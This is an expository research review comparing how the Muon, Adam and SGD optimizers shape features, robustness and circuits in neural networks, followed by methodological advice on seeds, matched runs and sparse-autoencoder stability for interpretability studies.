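*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reached the same conclusion for larger sets of facts. A sign-based optimizer could match Muon if it worked in the right coordinates, but in practice nobody knows them. The paper also proved that under gradient descent, the loss on a fact with frequency p falls like 1/(pt), where t is training time. A fact 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under Muon, the loss on every fact falls at the same exponential rate.

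Both theories assume that the facts have perpendicular vectors. Language models probably store too many facts for that and rely on superposition, so the theories can't show whether Muon still treats rare and common facts equally when their vectors overlap.

The experiments suggest that much of the advantage carries over to real transformers. Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With SGD, Adam or Muon, the model learned almost perfectly about the people who appeared often. For the rare ones, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did much better than Adam. The gap between Muon and Adam shrank when the people appeared about equally often.

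Wang and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on web text, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The loss after 10,000 steps shows where Muon helps:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| Query, key, value, output and feed-forward | 3.565 |

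Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gives 94% of the full improvement. Using it only for the query and key matrices gives 9%, although these contain as many weights as the value and output matrices. Earlier work located stored facts in the value, output and feed-forward matrices, so these results fit the idea that Muon mainly helps with storing facts. On a task that depended mostly on the query and key matrices, Muon was about as good as Adam on rare cases.

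Adam and Muon models might therefore differ more in what attention heads write to the residual stream than in which tokens they attend to, although a small effect on the loss doesn't guarantee a small effect on the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found that Muon also gave the query and key matrices more even singular values.

### Robustness and transfer

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* tests whether models trained with Muon handle damaged inputs and new tasks better than models trained with Adam. The image models were ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-S (a small vision transformer). The researchers tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. To test transfer, they froze each image model and trained only a new linear classifier on top of it. They also tested a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model on text with typos,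 then fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

| Model and test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, accuracy at recognizing car models | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, accuracy at recognizing car models | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typos | 39.7 | Not tested | 37.9 |
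| GPT-2, perplexity after fine-tuning on Alpaca instructions | 16.3 | Not tested | 15.1 |

Muon is best in every row, though its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is small. All the fine-tuning used Adam, so the last row reflects differences from pretraining. However, the models had the same training budget but not the same loss, so some of Muon's advantage could come from having learned more in the same time, as in the experiment with rare people.

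The researchers also fitted linear probes that predict a model's final scores from each layer's hidden states, and measured the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. In the last layer of ViT-S, this margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. In a 354-million-parameter GPT-2, the average margin over all layers was nearly the same with Muon (−3.04) and Adam (−3.07). Margins are an imperfect measure of feature quality, because a model can enlarge a positive margin by scaling up all its scores without changing any prediction.

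Hidden states had a higher effective rank with Muon than with Adam, meaning roughly that they used more directions. In the smaller GPT-2, effective rank averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In ViT-S, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. The gap was much narrower in the larger GPT-2, which had only one run for each optimizer, at 29.7 with Muon and 28.3 with Adam.

This version of effective rank uses squared singular values, so a single dominant direction can distort it. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the total squared size of the hidden states and 100 others share the rest equally. The effective rank is 2.2. If the dominant direction's share falls to 80%, the effective rank rises to 4.1, although the model still uses 101 directions. Adam tends to produce larger outlier dimensions, and the paper doesn't appear to subtract the average hidden state before computing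 the rank. The higher rank under Muon could therefore partly reflect smaller outliers rather than more features. Recomputing the rank without the largest few directions would help separate these explanations.

The paper's theory does compare optimizers at equal loss, in a linear classifier whose classes come in groups, like breeds of dog. Each class has a feature of strength a that it shares with the other n − 1 classes in its group, and a feature of its own with strength b. The theory then measures how strongly the classifier separates groups from each other, relative to how strongly it separates classes within a group:

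Muon: √(1 + a²n/b²)
Sign-only Adam: 1 + an/b

With 100 classes in each group and equally strong features, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam, so Adam relies much more on the group features. The paper proves that Muon therefore has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than Adam at any given loss. So at least in this simple model, Muon's advantage doesn't come only from learning faster.

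### Shortcuts and shared rules

Learning weak features early is less helpful if those features are misleading. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position also revealed the digit. They then tested it on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the one drawn.

With SGD, the network relied on the digit's shape for longer, and at the end of training it still followed the shape more often than the pixel. With Muon, it started using the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often. The pixel's brightness in training determined which optimizer did better on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy because it learned mainly the shape. When the pixel was very bright, SGD learned mainly the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned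 both.

A network trained with orthogonalized updates can also fail to learn a rule that several tasks share. In another experiment, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each of which encoded them differently, and had to send the matching vector to one of seven outputs. Every source and output shared one hidden layer, and the correct vector for a given number was the same for all of them. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output.

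The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the combinations it had never seen. The one trained with Spectral GD, a simplified Muon without momentum, learned the 14 training combinations perfectly but generalized poorly to the others. Its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank than the SGD network's, which was about 4, the number of dimensions the task needs. Because both networks fitted the training data perfectly, a difference in training speed can't explain this result.

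The likely reason is that a shared solution receives gradients from every combination that uses it. These gradients add up, so SGD learns a shared solution faster than separate solutions for each combination. Orthogonalization removes this advantage by discarding the size of the gradient.

Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for the same problem in a two-layer transformer. The model had to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size, called the skip. For example, a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on a skip of −2. When trained with SGD, it predicted these unseen sequences nearly as well as those with a skip of 2, but it did poorly when trained with Muon. The SGD model relied mostly on one of the two attention heads in each layer, while the Muon model used both more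 equally.

This is weak evidence about language models, because SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers made the setup more realistic. Adding layer normalization, adding feed-forward layers, and using the standard cross-entropy loss each made SGD fail on the unseen skip. Adam and AdamW failed even in the original setup. The result therefore gives no reason to think Adam finds shared rules that Muon misses.

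The cause of Muon's failure is also uncertain. Dragutinović and colleagues suspect the model learned related skips in separate heads, but a Muon model with only one head per layer failed too. They found some evidence that the order of learning matters. When they trained a model with AdamW but let the weights start learning one head at a time, it did better on the unseen skip, though the improvement depended heavily on the learning rate. Introducing the skips gradually to a Muon model didn't help.

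### Why both results can be true

Muon may learn more of the available features, whether or not they are useful, which would explain how it can be better at robustness and transfer but worse at finding shared rules. A model that has learned several ways to recognize an object can still use one if noise hides another. Small differences between classes are weak features in the original task, but a new task may depend on them. In the digit task, though, the extra feature was a pixel that could mislead the network, and in the linear network, the extra directions came from storing one rule several times.

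SGD beat Muon on the artificial tasks, but the robustness paper mainly compares Muon with Adam. That paper left SGD out of the GPT-2 experiments because SGD doesn't train such models effectively in that setting. So it is unclear whether a language model trained with SGD to the same loss would find more general rules than one trained with Muon.

One can't tell from effective rank which kind of solution is better. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* treats a high rank as a sign of rich features, while Dragutinović and colleagues treat it as a sign of memorization in the linear network. Both readings are reasonable for the tasks studied. To choose between them for a language model, one would need to know what the extra directions represent. Dragutinović and colleagues do cite a study in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained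 with Adam or SGD.

### Consequences for probes, feature counts and circuits

Probes can miss differences between optimizers. In the digit experiment, linear probes on the last hidden layer recovered the shape and the pixel perfectly in both the SGD and Muon networks. But the networks gave the two features different weight in their answers, which was visible only on images where the features disagreed.

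If Muon learns rare features sooner, a sparse autoencoder might find more features in a Muon model than in an Adam model trained for the same number of steps. That difference could be lasting, or it could disappear with more training of the Adam model. Comparing the models at equal loss would help, but models with the same average loss can still differ on rare text.

Comparing models by reconstruction error can also favor Adam over Muon. In the smaller GPT-2, the ten strongest directions accounted for 86.3% of the total squared size of the hidden states under Adam and 82.7% under Muon. A method that captured only these directions would leave 13.7% unexplained in the Adam model and 17.3% in the Muon model, about a quarter more. The Muon model would look harder to interpret even if its individual features were just as clear.

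Circuits may differ in size even when the computation is the same. Dragutinović and colleagues simulated a simplified attention layer with 20 heads on a task that needed only two. The model trained with gradient descent used two heads, and the one trained with Muon used all 20. If the heads each model used contributed equally, deleting one of them would remove half of the computation in the first model and 5% in the second. A researcher who deletes one head at a time could easily find the circuit in the first model and overlook it in the second. Deleting groups of heads would make the comparison fairer.

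Wang's work on modular addition is the closest to a matched circuit comparison of Adam and Muon, but it doesn't show whether the networks used the same algorithm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues and the robustness paper compare language models using singular values, margins and performance. These measurements are good evidence that the optimizer changes a model's internal geometry, but they can't show whether an Adam model and a Muon model contain the same features or circuits.

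## How to test whether a finding depends on training choices

To learn whether a feature or circuit depends on the optimizer, researchers have to retrain the model with a different optimizer and look for the feature or circuit again. The results can be hard to interpret because a new optimizer usually also changes how fast the model learns, and random differences between runs can look like effects of the optimizer.

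### Matching the runs

Ideally, the two runs differ in one setting and share everything else, including the initial weights and the order of the training data. The learning rate is an exception when the runs use different optimizers, because the same rate can produce steps of very different sizes. Each optimizer therefore needs its own search for a good learning rate, with about the same number of attempts. Researchers should pick the rate with the lowest validation loss, because picking the one that gives the clearest circuits would partly decide the result in advance.

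When researchers search over learning rates under AdamW, they need to adjust the decay coefficient so that its product with the learning rate stays constant. Otherwise, the search also changes the strength of weight decay.

Even well-tuned optimizers learn at different speeds. Suppose a researcher counts the features in one layer and gets these invented results:

| Model | Validation loss | Features found |
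|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10,000 steps | 3.0 | 400 |
| Muon, 7,000 steps | 3.0 | 410 |
| Muon, 10,000 steps | 2.9 | 520 |

The Muon model has 120 more features after the same number of steps but only 10 more at the same loss, so most of the difference comes from Muon learning more per step. Comparing only at equal steps can also make undertraining look like superposition. Reaching equal loss with a slow optimizer such as SGD takes a lot of compute, because it may need many times as many steps.

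A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs somewhat from a finished model because the learning rate is usually still high at that point. A fairer comparison would use a separate, shorter Muon run that ends at a loss of 3.0 with its learning rate fully decayed.

### How many seeds

Suppose that a score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 5, and that its average differs by 8 points between two optimizers. These numbers are invented too. With n seeds per optimizer, the standard error of the difference is

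5 × √(2/n)

With three seeds, the standard error is about 4.1, so the difference is about 2 standard errors. With ten seeds, the standard error is about 2.2, so the difference is about 3.6 standard errors.

A difference of two standard errors is weaker evidence when there are only six runs, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from those same runs. A conventional 5% significance test requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors with six runs, compared with 2.1 with twenty. If the true difference is 8, an experiment with three seeds per optimizer could easily give an estimate anywhere from 0 to 16.

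Some runs also go wrong in ways that a standard deviation describes badly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and identical hyperparameters. Performance was mostly consistent, but two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in their loss and ended up clearly worse. A random sample of three of those ten models would include at least one of the bad runs 53% of the time. If a bad run like this fell in the Muon group of an optimizer comparison, its poor results could be wrongly attributed to Muon.

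Researchers should therefore decide what counts as a failed run before looking inside the models. Stopping bad runs early to save money is difficult. The internal statistics of the two bad runs became unusual long before their performance dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

### Crossing the settings

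Changing one setting at a time can give the wrong answer if the effect of one setting depends on another. OrthoAdam, for example, removed outlier dimensions only in combination with two changes to the architecture. A crossed design can detect this because it includes a model trained with every combination of settings, such as AdamW and Muon, each with and without weight decay.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and scored how well the learned directions matched those features. They tested whether it helps to undo a transformation that stretches some directions 100 times more than others. When the data generator created the features first and stretched them afterward, undoing the stretch raised the score from 0.50 to 0.84. When it created the features directly in the final coordinates,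 the same change lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.48. The average score over the two datasets changed by only 0.01, so a researcher who looked only at that average might have concluded that the choice doesn't matter.

Crossed designs require many training runs. Two optimizers, three strengths of weight decay, five learning rates and ten seeds make 300 runs. Tuning the learning rate with two seeds per setting and then running ten new seeds at the best rate cuts the total to 120. Measuring an interaction, such as how much the optimizer's effect changes with weight decay, means subtracting one difference from another, so it takes twice as many seeds per combination to match the precision of a simple difference. Crossing every setting is practical for small models but probably not for large ones, where a reasonable compromise is to cross only the settings that interacted at small scale.

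### What agreement between models can show

Because retraining is expensive, researchers usually argue that a finding is general by showing it appears in several existing models. In the simplest version, they compare models that differ only in random seed.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons across models trained from five seeds. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another model over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the highest correlation they could get with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other models, was above 0.5. In the smallest GPT-2, 4.2% of neurons were universal, compared with about 1.2% in the next size up. Many had clear meanings. For example, 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each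 had a universal neuron that responded to it.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), found that the share of universal neurons in the smallest GPT-2 rose from 4.7% to 5.7% between training steps 100,000 and 300,000. The exact share means little because it depends on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. It was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions a lot, while zeroing all the others hardly changed them. Taken literally, this result would mean that about 95% of the feed-forward neurons do almost nothing, which is surprising enough that someone should replicate it.

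Gurnee and colleagues list the optimizer and regularization among the things one could vary, but they varied only the seed. They assumed this was the smallest change, so it would give a rough upper limit on how similar models could be after larger changes. If few neurons match across seeds, individual neurons are a poor unit for comparing optimizers, because most won't match even if the optimizer has no effect.

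Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared whole sets of features across models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired features active on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired directions were arranged similarly. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the two arrangements scored 0.70 on a measure of how well they line up, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. They scored only 0.195 on a stricter measure based on the distances between features. These scores describe a favorable subset, because the researchers typically kept only about 20% of the pairs after removing features for things like punctuation and pairs without a top token in common. Their main comparisons were all within one model family.

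In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four model families by training a single sparse autoencoder on models from Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own weights for translating into and out of the shared features. The shared autoencoder explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Part of the agreement between models comes from the training objective, which rewards features that let one model's activations predict another's. The researchers claim only that a shared set of features can be learned for the models they tested.

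Such agreement is good evidence that a finding doesn't depend on the seed or, in the last case, on one developer's data. But it can't rule out effects of training settings that all the models share. If Adam causes a pattern, the pattern will appear in every Adam-trained model, just as it would if language itself caused it. Outlier dimensions are the best example. Macocco and colleagues found them in all eight models they studied, from several developers, yet a small transformer trained with SGD had none. Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have increasingly appeared as deep learning "converged on best practices". Some of these phenomena could be consequences of those practices.

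Shared training settings may also explain why different models change at the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how fast the directions found by linear probes changed during training in the Pythia models. At every model size, the rate of change roughly followed the learning rate, peaking around step 2,000 and then declining. All the runs used the same type of learning rate schedule, so the consistent timing may come from that schedule. Trott's finding that previous-token heads emerge around step 1,000 also comes from Pythia models, so the same caveat applies.

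Agreement between models is more informative if they had different training recipes. If a circuit appears in both DeepSeek-V4, which uses Muon for most of its matrices, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses AdamW, it probably doesn't depend on how AdamW updates those matrices. If it appears in only one, the optimizer is one of many possible reasons, because the models also differ in data and architecture. Showing that the optimizer caused the difference requires retraining.

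### How an L1 penalty distorts features

Training a sparse autoencoder also requires choosing an optimizer, sparsity penalty, size and seed, and any of these can change the features that researchers report, even if the language model stays the same.

The original type uses an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the feature activations to the squared reconstruction error. Take one feature whose direction has length 1 and whose true activation is a. If the autoencoder assigns it the activation z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, and setting the slope to zero gives

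z = a − λ/2

The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every active feature. With λ at 0.4, a true activation of 1 becomes 0.8, one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.2 becomes 0.

This can create a false difference between optimizers. If all the activations in a Muon model are half as large as in an Adam model, the feature with an activation of 1 now has an activation of 0.5. The same penalty reduces it to 0.3, a loss of 40% instead of 20%, and removes more of the weak features. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average size before training the autoencoders reduces this problem. TopK autoencoders avoid it because they have no L1 penalty and keep the k largest activations for each token. Gated autoencoders reduce the shrinkage by deciding separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

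Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders with Adam or AdamW, so rotating the activations first can change the path training takes, as Xiao and Wilson point out. Autoencoder results might therefore differ between language models with and without outlier dimensions partly because of the autoencoder's optimizer. Training more autoencoders on randomly rotated activations would show how large this effect is.

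### Features that change with the seed

Changing only a sparse autoencoder's seed can change many of the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the initial weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for a much larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder misses meaningful features that another would find. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features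 with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds.

The earlier studies had used smaller autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more consistent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on a middle layer of GPT-2, using 96 seeds in their main experiment. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. Their results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose because they compared only the directions for writing features.

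| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

L1 autoencoders are the most consistent but reconstruct activations least accurately. Their consistency doesn't prove that they find the features the model uses. They all share the same penalty, which may push every run toward the same distorted answer, much as a shared optimizer can make findings agree across language models.

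The unstable features don't seem to be pure noise. Their directions differ from run to run, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they span nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space each time. In an artificial dataset, features with their own directions reappeared almost always, while 20 features sharing a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Researchers who compare optimizers should therefore compare these subspaces as well as individual features.

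Training an autoencoder on more tokens makes its features more stable, but only up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with far fewer tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features have stabilized.

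A shared seed can make features look more general than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains at least part of an earlier finding that neighboring layers of Gemma 2 have matching features.

### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual quality scores can distinguish learned features from random ones. In their main baseline, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoders trained this way scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73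 against 0.72).

This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions that component can point in many directions. With fully frozen directions, the explained variance in one comparison was 0.58, against 0.85 for ordinary training and 0.79 for the main baseline. The frozen version also did worse at editing facts, though at one setting it matched ordinary training at detecting concepts. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the interpretability and detection scores than against reconstruction.

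Equal interpretability scores for an Adam model and a Muon model are weak evidence that their features are equally clear, since nearly random features score almost as high. It also helps to check whether the features reappear across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still score high on interpretability, but few of them reappeared across seeds.

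Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Missing rare features is a serious problem for comparing Muon with Adam, which probably differ most in how well they learn such features.

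### Separating the autoencoder from the model

A comparison of two optimizers needs to measure the effect of the autoencoder's seed as well. One way is to train several language models with each optimizer and several autoencoders on each model, then match features at every level. Directions in separately trained models aren't directly comparable, so the matching has to use activations on the same text. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

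| What differs between the two autoencoders | Matching features |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder seed | 60% |
| Autoencoder seed and language model seed | 45% |
| Autoencoder seed, language model seed and optimizer | 43% |

Changing the optimizer adds only about 2 percentage points to the share of mismatched features. The other rows show that most of the 57% mismatch in the last row would occur anyway, so the last row alone overstates how many features depend on the optimizer.

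Another test could build on the method of Ognev and colleagues, which can add a new model after training by freezing the shared features and training only the weights that translate into and out of them. One could build the shared features from AdamW models, then add two new models that are identical except that one was trained with AdamW and the other with Muon. If the shared features reconstruct the Muon model less well than the AdamW model, each relative to an autoencoder trained on that model alone, then the AdamW features don't fully cover what the Muon model learned.
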